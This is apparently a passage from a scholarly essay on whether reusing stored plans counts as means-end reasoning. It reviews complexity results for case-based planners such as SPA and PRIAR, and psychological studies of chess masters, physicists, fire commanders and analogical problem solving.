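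Finding a suitable plan in memory is another obstacle. Nebel and Koehler define the best match as the renaming that makes the old and new problems share the most goals, with ties broken by how many facts about the starting state they share. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general. In Blocksworld it is easy if the goal is one tower, since the order of the blocks leaves few renamings to try, but NP-hard if the goal has several towers. Planning in Blocksworld is easy in both cases, provided the plan need not be the shortest. A Blocksworld planner that requires the best match can therefore take longer to find an old plan than to make a new one.

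### Where reuse does save work

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that reuse will save time, but they do not show that it usually fails to. Nebel and Koehler expect it to help in many cases. They also point out that existing planners do not try to keep as much of an old plan as possible. SPA, for instance, uses the old plan as a starting point in the search tree.

Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau, in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* (2002), make a similar point about planners that replay old decisions, as Prodigy/Analogy does. In their example, one truck brings a package from A to B, a second truck brings another from D to B, and the first truck then takes both to C. In the new problem the second truck is unavailable. Replay gets the first truck to B, where the next recorded decision is to load the second package, which isn't there. The program stops replaying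 and either plans the rest from scratch or looks for another case. A planner that had to preserve the old plan would have sent the first truck to D for the package and back to B, then carried on as before. Replay does not do this, so the result about how hard it is to preserve steps does not apply to it.

Au and colleagues write as if that result applied to SPA and PRIAR, but Nebel and Koehler say explicitly that it does not describe existing systems. The distinction between replaying decisions and altering steps therefore matters less here than Au and colleagues suggest. The result applies to planners that must preserve old steps, and neither kind has to.

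Au and colleagues also calculate how much replay can reduce search. If a solution takes d decisions and l of them are replayed and survive into the final plan, the number of possibilities falls from about b<sup>d</sup> to about b<sup>d−l</sup>. In the four-block tower, seven of the eleven decisions could survive, leaving four to make. If none survive, the planner faces the same b<sup>d</sup> possibilities as when planning from scratch. This is compatible with Nebel and Koehler's theorems, because replay can greatly reduce search without being guaranteed to reduce it at all. The calculation leaves out the work of finding the right case.

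In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013) examined whether adapting an old plan is guaranteed to be fast when it needs only a few extra steps. They looked for conditions under which the time needed grows steeply only with some small quantity, such as the number of added steps, and not with the size of the whole problem. In their basic setting, a planner keeps the old plan intact and adds steps before or after it.

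Adapting a plan can be hard even when only a few steps need to be added. With 1,000 possible actions and four steps to add, there are a trillion sequences to consider. Limiting the added steps to a short list of actions does help, even if the planner can use each action many times. A few actions can produce only a limited number of different situations, so a program can check them all. De Haan and colleagues suggest that repairing a plan after something goes wrong may therefore be manageable when limited resources leave few actions available.

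The guarantee disappears if the planner may insert steps anywhere in the old plan, even when only one action is available. De Haan and colleagues prove this with an old plan that repeatedly turns a switch off and then attempts a step that works only if the switch is on. The planner may insert a few steps that turn the switch on, and choosing where to insert them is the hard part. The proof depends on the convention that a step whose preconditions fail does nothing, whereas under Nebel and Koehler's definition such a step would invalidate the plan.

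In tests, reuse has both saved and wasted time. Hanks and Weld tested SPA on sixteen of the block-stacking tasks that Kambhampati and Hendler had used for PRIAR. Reusing a plan cut SPA's planning time by 18% to 67% compared with planning from scratch. The smallest saving came from adapting a three-block plan to a twelve-block problem, and the largest from adapting a ten-block plan to the same problem. PRIAR's savings were larger mainly because it was slow at planning from scratch, taking about twelve times as long as SPA on the twelve-block problem.

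These tests favoured reuse in some ways. As with PRIAR, the experimenters supplied the old plan, and they also gave SPA a rule to build towers from the bottom up. Nebel and Koehler ran SPA without its Blocksworld-specific guidance. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and new problems, adapting an old plan never took longer than planning from scratch, excluding matching time. When some blocks were already stacked at the start of both problems, adaptation sometimes took more than five times as long.

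Nebel and Koehler also tested a second planner, MRL, which constructs plans by logical proof. Reusing a plan always took MRL longer than planning from scratch in Blocksworld, but it saved time in a domain about managing email. Modifying the old plan took about as long in both domains. Matching objects in the old problem to objects in the new one was faster for email because a message can correspond only to another message and a mailbox only to another mailbox, while any block can correspond to any other.

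### Does the same computation mean the same kind of reasoning?

The argument that retrieval rules out means-end reasoning starts from the premise that a system which retrieves a plan does not infer it from the end. This premise is hard to apply to SPA if planning from scratch counts as means-end reasoning, because SPA inferred at least one step from the end. The goal required C to be on D and nothing in the plan achieved that, so SPA added that step, just as it would have done without an old plan.

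The two steps it kept are a harder case, because SPA did not choose them this time. It checked that they still led from facts now true to goals now wanted, and if a link had failed, it would have had to find new support for that condition. So the steps are in the plan because they help to achieve the new goal, which is close to what the definition of means-end reasoning requires. Someone who thinks reasoning must produce a new conclusion can reply that SPA only confirmed an old one. This objection is strongest for the reversed tower. Once the blocks are renamed, SPA makes no planning decisions, and only its check that the plan has no flaws could count as means-end reasoning. SPA's completeness does not settle the question, because it concerns what the program would do if the old plan failed, and here the old plan works.

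The complexity results are limited evidence that adapting and planning are the same activity, because they compare how hard the two problems are, not how a program solves them. Deciding which player can win from a given position in the board game Hex, generalised to boards of any size, is also PSPACE-complete, but it is a different activity from planning how to build a tower. The proof that adds goals one at a time does show that if a system could always extend a plan to meet one more goal, it could also plan from scratch by starting with an empty plan, so it would be wrong to call it only an adapter of plans. The proof does not show this for a system that succeeds only when the new problem is close to one it has seen.

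The case for treating adaptation as means-end reasoning also depends on SPA having causal links and a full description of the actions. A traveller who waits for the cancelled train, or swaps it for a bus merely because both are public transport, reuses an old plan without doing anything like fixing an open condition. Not all planners store what SPA stores, and *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* notes that it is hard even to define "an old plan" in a way that covers them all.

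Retrieval is a different computation again. Nebel and Koehler define the best match by counting shared goals and shared starting facts, without considering the available actions. They prove that finding this match is hard by translating a graph problem into it. That problem is to find a copy of a small network inside a larger one, and it involves no actions or means to an end. SPA's retrieval also begins by counting shared goals, but it breaks ties by picking the plan that would leave the fewest preconditions unsupported in the new starting state. That count depends on what each plan's steps need, so it roughly estimates how much planning remains.

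## Do skilled people recall what to do or work it out?

A programmer can inspect CHEF or SPA to see which steps of a plan came from the library, but psychologists have to infer from behaviour how much of a chess master's or fire chief's performance comes from memory. Since the 1970s, many of them have concluded that most of it does. On their account, people learn schemas from experience and store them in memory. A schema is a general pattern that links a type of problem to a way of solving it, and an expert succeeds mainly by recognising which type she is facing.

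### What a chess master remembers

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that Adriaan de Groot found no large differences in how masters and weaker players think about a move. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but they considered good moves, while weaker players spent a long time on the consequences of bad ones. Masters also remembered positions well enough to rebuild a board almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

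Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On boards from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remembered each as a single item.

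The result for random boards has not held up completely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that stronger players remember more of a random board than weaker players. This still fits chunking theory, because a player who has stored tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance.

These experiments tested memory for positions, not the choice of moves. Chase and Simon hypothesise that familiar patterns also bring good moves to mind, so that "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" replaces what was once deliberate deduction. Even if they are right, the master's advantage came from small patterns that recur in many games, not from looking up whole games as CHEF looks up whole recipes. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions within a second, yet he rebuilt those four hardly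 better than the other five (83% of pieces correct against 79%).

### How physicists sort problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied problem types more directly. They asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The participants could not use pencil and paper while sorting.

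Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them, while the doctoral students sorted by the law of physics that solves them. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked quite different, because the conservation of energy solves both.

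The experts needed some time to recognise a problem's type, spending about 45 seconds on each in the first sort, while the undergraduates spent about 30. One explanation is that the experts had to infer which physical law applied, whereas objects such as an inclined plane are mentioned in the problem.

In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which they varied the objects and the governing law separately. An undergraduate sorted the problems by object, and a physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers had intended. Each result comes from one person, and the professor had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the same problems for another task.

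Later research makes the contrast less sharp. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, and found considerable overlap between introductory and graduate students. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mostly on the underlying principle, but superficial resemblance still made their judgements worse.

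### Working forwards and working backwards

If experts recognise a type of problem and already know how to solve it, they should not need to search backwards from the goal. In a 1980 *Science* article that Hambrick (1998) summarises, Jill Larkin and colleagues reported that physics experts work from the given quantities to the unknown one, while novices work backwards from the unknown.

Hambrick's example is a block sliding down a slope of length l, at an angle x to the horizontal, with a coefficient of friction y. The task is to find its speed v at the bottom. Assume that it starts from rest, and write g for the acceleration due to gravity. A novice starts from v and looks for an equation that contains it, such as

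v² = 2al

She knows l but not the acceleration a, so finding a becomes a subgoal. That requires the force on the block, which in turn requires the friction, and so on until she reaches quantities in the question. This is means-ends analysis. An expert sees a block on a rough slope and starts with what she has. She works out

a = g(sin x − y cos x)

and then v = √(2al). Both use the same physics, and their finished answers might look identical on paper.

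Larkin and colleagues explain the expert's method with production rules, which pair a condition with an action. One rule is roughly "if you know all the other quantities in an equation, solve for the remaining one". Their computer simulations, which used such rules, reproduced the differences between experts and novices fairly well. Rules of this kind could therefore produce the behaviour, though other mechanisms might too.

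The educational psychologist John Sweller used this contrast to criticise how schools teach. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) he argued that schemas are the main thing that distinguishes experts from novices, and that solving ordinary problems is a poor way to acquire them. A student who works backwards from v has to keep in mind the goal, the quantities she knows, the gap between them and a growing list of subgoals. These take up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and leave her little capacity to notice what type of problem this is and which first step suits it. So she may get the right answer and still have to search again next time. Sweller supports this with a computational model and experimental evidence.

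Similar results come from chemistry. Heyworth (1989), in *Expert-Novice Differences in the Solving of a Basic Problem in Chemistry*, found that expert school students mostly recognised the problem and worked forwards with a procedure they already knew, while novices used means-ends analysis to try to construct one. But all the students had several strategies, and which one they used depended on how familiar the problem was, so the same student could recall a procedure for one problem and try to construct one for another.

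### Can using a schema be means-end reasoning?

This literature treats schemas and means-ends analysis as alternatives, but means-ends analysis is only one method of search. Experts who have stopped using it, at least on familiar problems, can still reason from ends to means in the wider sense. An expert can calculate the acceleration first because she knows that it will give her the speed, even if she never worked backwards to find that out.

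The physics experiments offer some evidence that experts' goals guide them. Two problems in the second sorting study had the same wording except for the final question, but different laws governed them. An expert who looked only at the situation would have put them in the same pile. To separate them, she had to consider what she was asked to find. Her goal therefore helps to select the schema, whereas a traveller's goal plays no such part when the word "airport" merely brings the 7:15 train to mind.

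The rule that Larkin and colleagues propose, "If you know all the other quantities, solve for the remaining one", contains no goal. A program that followed only this rule would calculate whatever it could until it happened to produce the speed. This works for a block on a slope because there are few quantities to calculate. If the question gave more information, the program would also calculate useless results, and an expert who avoids this must have some idea of which quantities lead to the answer. The order of her equations can't show whether she has that idea while solving an easy problem, since she would write them in the same order either way.

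Not everyone accepts that practised skill and means-ends analysis are opposed. Anderson regards Newell and Simon's account of means-ends problem solving as a general description of how human thought is organised. He adds that production rules grow stronger with practice, which is meant to explain why people improve. On this view, an expert's fast, familiar steps are still means-ends problem solving, but with a great deal of practice behind them.

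### Fire commanders and the imagined rescue

Unlike a physics student, the officer in charge at a fire may have only seconds to choose a method. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 challenging or unusual incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments at which a commander could have done more than one thing. At 127 of these (81%), the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action. Commanders compared options at 18 and had to invent one at the other 11.

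The commanders seldom felt that they had made a decision. Klein and colleagues looked first for signs of deliberation and tried other explanations only when they found none, which makes the result more convincing. But the result depends on what the commanders remembered, in a few cases more than five years later. Often a commander could name no alternative to what he had done, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one before they could count the moment as a decision point. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way.

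In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, a commander uses his goals, what he sees and his knowledge of causes to recognise a type of situation. He then has expectations about what will happen next and a list of possible actions, with the most typical first. If the situation fits the type well, he carries out the first action. If something seems different, he imagines carrying out the action, then goes ahead, changes it, or drops it and considers the next one.

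One commander arrived at a motorway bridge where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. Two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The standard equipment is a harness that snaps on from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and his crew. He thought attaching the harness from behind would strain her back. The next item on his list, a rescue strap, also attaches from the front, so he rejected that too. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It can go on from behind and has a single buckle. Less than a minute after he arrived, he ordered his crew to fetch one.

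In this episode, the commander recalled each piece of equipment he considered and never compared two of them. But he rejected the harness because it would not get the woman down safely, and he chose the ladder belt because he thought it would. Unlike a separate validator, he also wanted the rescue to succeed and acted on the result of his check.

The commander's check was also incomplete, as PRIAR's is when its descriptions of actions leave something out. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the belt was too loose for the woman, who was slim. She slipped through it and fell, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied an ordinary rope to her wrists.

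Klein and colleagues report that commanders made most decisions immediately, without conscious evaluation. These decisions are harder to interpret. In one house fire, the commander sent a crew inside with a hose. He never considered breaking the back windows and spraying water in, which might have been faster. When the interviewers raised this option, he explained that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. So he knew the purpose of the standard method, and would presumably have dropped it in a building that was not worth saving. A critic can reply that he may have thought of this reason only during the interview.

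### Do chess masters also look ahead?

Chess players have more time to think than firefighters do, and psychologists disagree about how much that time matters. Gobet and Simon argue that skill in chess depends mainly on recognition. Their evidence includes a 1996 study of games Garry Kasparov played while he was world champion. Kasparov sometimes played several strong opponents at once, which left him far less time for each move than in a tournament. If he normally won by calculating far ahead, his results in these games should have been much worse. They were only slightly worse, so Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to chess at this level than looking ahead does.

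One objection is that players can still search when they have less time. A world champion may calculate a good deal in a few seconds, so we can't tell from the results how much of his play was recall. Critics have also compared grandmasters' quick games with their games at the normal, slower pace, and found more and larger mistakes in the quick ones. Extra time therefore helps even the best players, but they may not spend all of it looking ahead, since they could also use it to notice more patterns.

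The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because the theory of chunks includes search. A pattern on the board brings a move to mind, the player imagines making it, and the imagined position contains new patterns that suggest what might come next. If this is how masters look ahead, they recall moves to consider and then imagine making them to see where they lead. De Groot's finding that masters consider no more moves than weaker players fits this account. So does the pattern that Klein and colleagues saw in his work, in which a grandmaster picks a favourite move and then examines it in increasing depth.

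Stronger evidence that skill increases search comes from a simpler game. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied people who took turns placing pieces on a small board, trying to get four in a row. They fitted a computer model to the players' moves. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead through possible continuations. The fitted model searched more deeply for better players than for weaker ones, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The better players also remembered the boards more accurately.

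Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the depth of search from the model rather than observing it directly, although they checked the model against response times and eye movements. Their players had also practised much less than a chess master who has played for decades. So the result shows that people can improve at a game partly by looking further ahead, even while their memory for positions improves too. It does not show that chess masters look further ahead than strong amateurs.

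### How much of skilled planning is recall?

Fire command is the only one of these activities with a usable percentage for how often decisions rely on recognition, and it varies with how familiar the situation was. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, escalated for about a week before it was contained, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. In Klein and colleagues' data, commanders at the pumping station relied on recognition in 10 of 22 decisions (45%), compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in all the other incidents. The comparison is rough, since officers at the pumping station often decided in groups and had hours to do it.

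The 87% counts decisions in which a commander recognised the situation and took a typical course of action without weighing it against another. Some commanders may have first imagined the action and checked that it would work, but Klein and colleagues do not report how often this happened. So even 87% does not measure the share of decisions made without means-end reasoning, and it gives no direct evidence of whether commanders who acted at once knew what the action was for.

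The evidence on physics and chemistry problems indicates that recall plays the largest part in familiar textbook exercises, where experts already have a procedure, and a smaller part when students face an unfamiliar kind of problem. It does not show what percentage of planning is recall. The sorting experiments can't be used to estimate this, because the participants did not solve the problems.

In chess, the percentage of play that comes from recall may not be well defined. A master who recalls a promising move, imagines the reply and rejects the move has used both memory and inference in one decision. Counting the moves he recalled would make his play look like recall, while timing how long he examined them could make it look like search.

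## How do people fit a remembered solution to a new problem?

Studies of experts can't separate what an expert remembers from what she works out, because researchers don't know everything she has in memory. Psychologists have avoided this problem by teaching people one solution in the laboratory and then giving them a different problem that the same solution fits.

### The general and the doctor

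In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy an inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. A good answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

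Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. He needs his whole army, but the dictator has mined every road with explosives that only a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

Of 50 students who read no story, 8% thought of using converging rays. Of 47 who had the story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% proposed at least the core of that solution. So most people can apply a solution from warfare to medicine when someone points them to it.

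Another experiment tested whether students would use a remembered story without being told to. They memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the ray problem. Gick and Holyoak told one group that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one or how. Eleven of those 12 students (92%) found the converging-rays solution. Without the hint, three of 15 did (20%), and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the three had used the story. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 33 of its 43 points on average.

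The students who missed the answer therefore had the solution in memory and could probably have used it. They failed to retrieve it because nothing in the doctor's problem brought the general to mind. The groups were small, and the failure was less common when students memorised only the fortress story. About four in ten then found the answer before any hint, and about three-quarters by the end. Starting on the ray problem before reading the story did not make students more likely to notice the connection. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people with the hint did significantly better than people without it.

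Hammond's cooking program CHEF would have fared better than the students if someone had filed the story for it under a suitable goal, such as "overpower something without harming what surrounds it". The students had apparently filed it under armies and fortresses. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) later tried to get people to store the general idea by having them summarise a single story, or by giving them the principle in words or as a diagram. These methods did little to help people notice the connection unprompted, but reading two analogous stories helped. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), comparing examples is now the best-established way of getting people to transfer a solution, because it makes the examples' shared structure more noticeable.

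### Being reminded of the wrong thing

People retrieve old solutions without help when the new problem looks like the old one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use example problems as guides, but that people do this much less often when the example and the new problem come from different fields and look dissimilar.

The psychologist Brian Ross studied these "remindings" in the 1980s. He taught beginners several ways of editing text on a computer, illustrating each with a different kind of text. Later, they tended to choose the method they had learned with a similar text, even though the subject of a text doesn't affect how to edit it.

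Ross also found that resemblance affects how people use an old solution after retrieving it. In his experiments on probability, someone might learn a formula from a problem about mechanics and cars, then meet another in which the two had swapped roles. People tended to put the new number of mechanics where the old one had gone, and got the wrong answer. They had picked a suitable formula but matched the numbers to its variables by resemblance, much as CHEF swaps one vegetable for another.

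### What is left to work out

Even students who knew that the fortress story was relevant had to add something to it. In the story, roads lead to the fortress from all sides, but the ray problem does not mention any paths into the body. People also do not readily think of a ray as something they can divide. One student took the idea of paths from the roads and then improved on it. He pointed out that a body has three dimensions, so the doctor could have "a whole ball of spokes going in".

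Another student read a version in which the general finds one road without mines. She looked for an equivalent route to the tumour and gave up because she thought some tissue would always be in the way. She had missed the oesophagus, which leads to the stomach. Even so, she was testing the old solution against the new goal.

Some students were less careful in a further experiment, where they had to think of their own ways to capture the fortress. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, and ten of these went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the other 21. The plan is reasonable for the army, because the groups can gather at the far end. But weak rays do nothing to the tumour, and Gick and Holyoak point out that spacing out the treatment affects tumour and healthy tissue equally. Some students may not have believed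 in the idea, since they were told to write down every proposal, including ones they later rejected.

Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, separated two parts of fitting an old solution to a new problem. Mapping means finding which elements of the old problem correspond to which elements of the new one. Adaptation means using those correspondences to build a procedure that solves the new problem. Researchers had tended to assume that anyone who managed the mapping could do the adaptation with little extra effort.

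They had 75 students study a problem about a garden. Arranging some plants in groups of 10, 4 or 5 leaves two over, while groups of 6 leave none. What is the smallest possible number of plants? The solution they taught has four steps:

1. Find the lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5, which is 20.
2. List its multiples: 20, 40, 60 and so on.
3. Add the two left over: 22, 42, 62 and so on.
4. Choose the first that 6 divides exactly, which is 42.

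The students then had to find the size of a marching band. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, rows of 5 leave nobody over, and the band has between 45 and 200 members. The same method works. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, and adding one to each of its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. Of these, only 25 and 145 are divisible by 5, and 25 is too small, so the band has 145 members.

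Novick and Holyoak varied how much help the students had with the band problem. These are the shares that successfully used the method from the garden:

| Help given | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| To use the garden problem | 35% |
| Also that band members are like plants, and rows like kinds of plant | 37% |
| Instead, which number corresponds to which | 50% |

Half the students given the most useful hint still failed, though most of them got part of the way. They knew which problem to use and that 12, 8 and 3 correspond to 10, 4 and 5. Forgetting the method probably doesn't explain this, because in a pilot study nine of the 11 students who never managed to use it could still recall it afterwards.

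Across both of Novick and Holyoak's experiments, 86% of adaptation errors involved numbers that students had to create, such as 24 and its multiples, which appear in neither the garden problem nor the band problem. Only 3% came from putting a wrong number from the new problem into the old procedure. Some students doubled each time, writing 24, 48, 96. More often, students added the leftover person too early and listed multiples of 25.

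A student who knows what the steps are for can easily see why multiples of 25 don't work. Bands of 24, 48 or 72 fill every row exactly, so adding one person at the end leaves one over. A band of 50 leaves two over in rows of 12. A student who lists multiples of 25 has probably remembered that the method involves adding and multiplying, but not why the adding comes last. The same weakness left extra egg white in CHEF's chocolate soufflé. Adapting the method correctly requires something closer to PRIAR's record of what each step contributes, or the ability to work that out again.

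In the second experiment, some students also learned why the elements corresponded, for instance that plants and band members are both things to be grouped. This made no reliable difference. But the explanations did not cover the purpose of each step, so this result does not show that knowing the purpose is useless.

The students could also solve the band problem without the old method, by testing multiples of 12 or of 5. When they had 15 minutes, about 60% got the right answer whichever hint they received. Those who used the garden method took 6.2 minutes on average, compared with 8.8 for those who solved it in other ways. The more useful hint also produced more correct answers only when Novick and Holyoak cut the time to seven minutes. Here the old solution saved people time on a problem they could have solved without it, roughly as the library does for PRIAR.

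Scores on a mathematics test predicted who would transfer the method, while scores on a standard test of verbal analogies did not. So adapting a solution seems to depend at least partly on knowledge of the subject, not just on a general talent for spotting parallels.

### The same puzzle in disguise

A change of story can also slow people down when they have no old solution to retrieve. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time, takes only the top disc from a peg, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 possible arrangements.

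In 1977 John Hayes and Herbert Simon published experiments with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which monsters hold globes. In some versions the monsters pass globes to one another, and in others each monster keeps its globe but can make it grow or shrink. All the versions have the same number of arrangements and allow the same moves between them as the original puzzle, so a planner that used only the logical structure would treat them identically. People took roughly twice as long to solve the versions in which the globes changed size.

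Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported in 1985 that the hardest versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle took people 16 times as long, on average, as the easiest. They traced much of the difference to working memory. People usually made moves at first that brought them little closer to the goal, then solved the puzzle quickly once they could plan two moves ahead. Rules that are hard to remember delay this planning. A player with real discs and pegs can see how the discs are stacked, but in the version where globes change size, she has to remember the rules and imagine the result of each move.

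Disguising a problem can hide a stored solution, as when people given the doctor's problem did not think of the general's solution, or it can make planning from scratch harder. A poor result on a disguised problem is not enough to tell which happened. People can also carry what they learn from one version of a problem to another. Gick and Holyoak cite Hayes and Simon as finding this with the Tower of Hanoi, but other researchers found no transfer between two river-crossing puzzles unless they told people which parts corresponded.

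### When an old method gets in the way

Remembering one solution can also stop people from thinking of others. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students without a story proposed an average of 2.12 ideas apart from the converging rays, while students with the fortress story proposed 1.17. More than a quarter of those without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. One student liked the converging-rays solution so much that he found it hard to think of any other.

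In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that people often reuse a practised method even when a simpler one would work. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, the way to get 100 is to fill the largest, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After several problems that could be solved this way, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while hardly anyone without the practice did. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

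Using the long method a second time is not obviously a failure of reasoning, because it reaches the goal and a person may sensibly stop looking once she has something that works. Another of Luchins's problems is more revealing because the practised method fails. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the goal is 25, but the method gives 42. Many people with practice still failed to see that 28 − 3 is the answer. They could check that the old method did not work but had trouble thinking of a new one.

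Strong chess players show the same effect. For two papers published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players positions with both a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked them to find the quickest win. Many experts found the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one. The familiar sequence lowered the experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller in stronger players, and the best were largely immune.

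In the other paper, the researchers tracked the players' eyes. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the win they already had. They were apparently sincere, so the old idea was directing their search without their knowing it. People's reports of their own thinking may therefore be unreliable, including those of the fire commanders who told Klein and colleagues that they had considered no alternatives.

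### Reusing parts of a plan

Most of these experiments involve a single insight or a calculation. There is less evidence about how people reuse parts of a plan with several steps, but Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) examined this closely in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*. They asked people to plan short routes between locations. According to a commentary on the study, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), participants began at a random location and gained or lost something with each move. Most moves changed the total only slightly, but three subtracted 70 and one added 140. Participants aimed to plan three to five moves with the best total, and the researchers did not tell them how to do this.

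Each location led to two others, so a five-move problem has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible routes. Someone who worked out the best one in full would value each move by adding its own payoff to the value of the best continuation:

Q<sub>d</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) + max<sub>a′</sub> Q<sub>d−1</sub>(s′, a′)

Here s is the current location, a is a move, R(s, a) is its payoff, s′ is where it leads, and d is the number of moves left. With no moves left, the value is zero. Huys and colleagues compared people's choices with this kind of full look-ahead and found that people used three shortcuts.

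The simplest method is pruning, or giving little weight to whatever comes after a large loss. Suppose one route yields −70, +140 and −20, a total of 50, and another yields +20, −20 and +20, a total of 20. A person who looks ahead fully picks the first route, despite its initial loss. A person who counts only 60% of what follows a large loss values the first route at −70 + 0.6 × 120 = 2 and picks the second.

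In fragmentation, a person splits a long problem into pieces and solves them in turn. If each move has two options, splitting five moves into three and two means comparing 8 routes and then 4, or 12 instead of 32. But the best first piece may end somewhere with poor onward moves. Even so, Huys and colleagues found that people chose subgoals that reduced calculation by nearly as much as possible.

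Memoization is a computing term for saving the answer to a calculation to avoid repeating it. The model represents this by keeping a record of the sequences a participant has used. When part of a problem is familiar, the model either works out a sequence with the other two shortcuts or reproduces a stored one. The more often the participant has used a sequence, the more likely the model is to reproduce it.

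Participants came to favour particular sequences for reaching their subgoals, and these preferences differed from person to person, which is evidence for memoization. Everyone faced the same payoffs, so their choices should have been more alike if they had calculated afresh each time. Differences in how people calculate could explain some of this variation, and the inference to memoization also depends on how well the model fits. The task is also far simpler than planning a journey or a rescue.

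*Heuristics of Control* (Dayan, 2015) describes this shortcut as the "storage and direct reproduction of sequences of actions arising from search". The participants who reproduced a sequence had therefore first found it by looking ahead, and they reused it to reach the same kind of subgoal. A person might recall two moves of a five-move plan and work out the other three, so there may be no single answer to whether she retrieved the plan or reasoned her way to it.

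A stored sequence can also be one of the options that a planner considers. Noémi Éltető and Peter Dayan built a computer model of this in *Habits of Mind* (2023). The model learns which actions often occur together and gives those sequences to a planner that searches through possible futures. The planner explores frequently used sequences first and can look several steps ahead by treating a whole sequence as one move. It then evaluates where the sequence leads, so it can reject a habit that does not suit the goal. In a tangram-like task of assembling shapes from smaller pieces, the stored sequences made planning faster and more accurate. This was a simulation, so it does not show that people plan this way.

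Carlos Correa and colleagues tested people more directly, by asking them to write short programs that produced a series of actions. Participants could name a group of actions and reuse it, so the researchers could see how they had divided up a plan instead of inferring it. People tended to write short programs that used few actions, as one would expect if they were saving effort. But they also reused groups of actions more than a preference for short programs could explain.

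## Is recalling or adapting a plan a piece of reasoning, on philosophers' accounts?

Psychologists can show that a person reused a plan, but whether she reasoned in doing so also depends on what reasoning is. Philosophers writing about inference often begin by noting that one thought can cause another without the thinker inferring it. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which seeing Aline makes a man drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline led to that belief, but he did not infer it from seeing her. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, has an example closer to retrieval. Someone notices the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop and remembers a building that stood there long ago. His belief about the sun caused his belief about the building, but only by reminding him of it.

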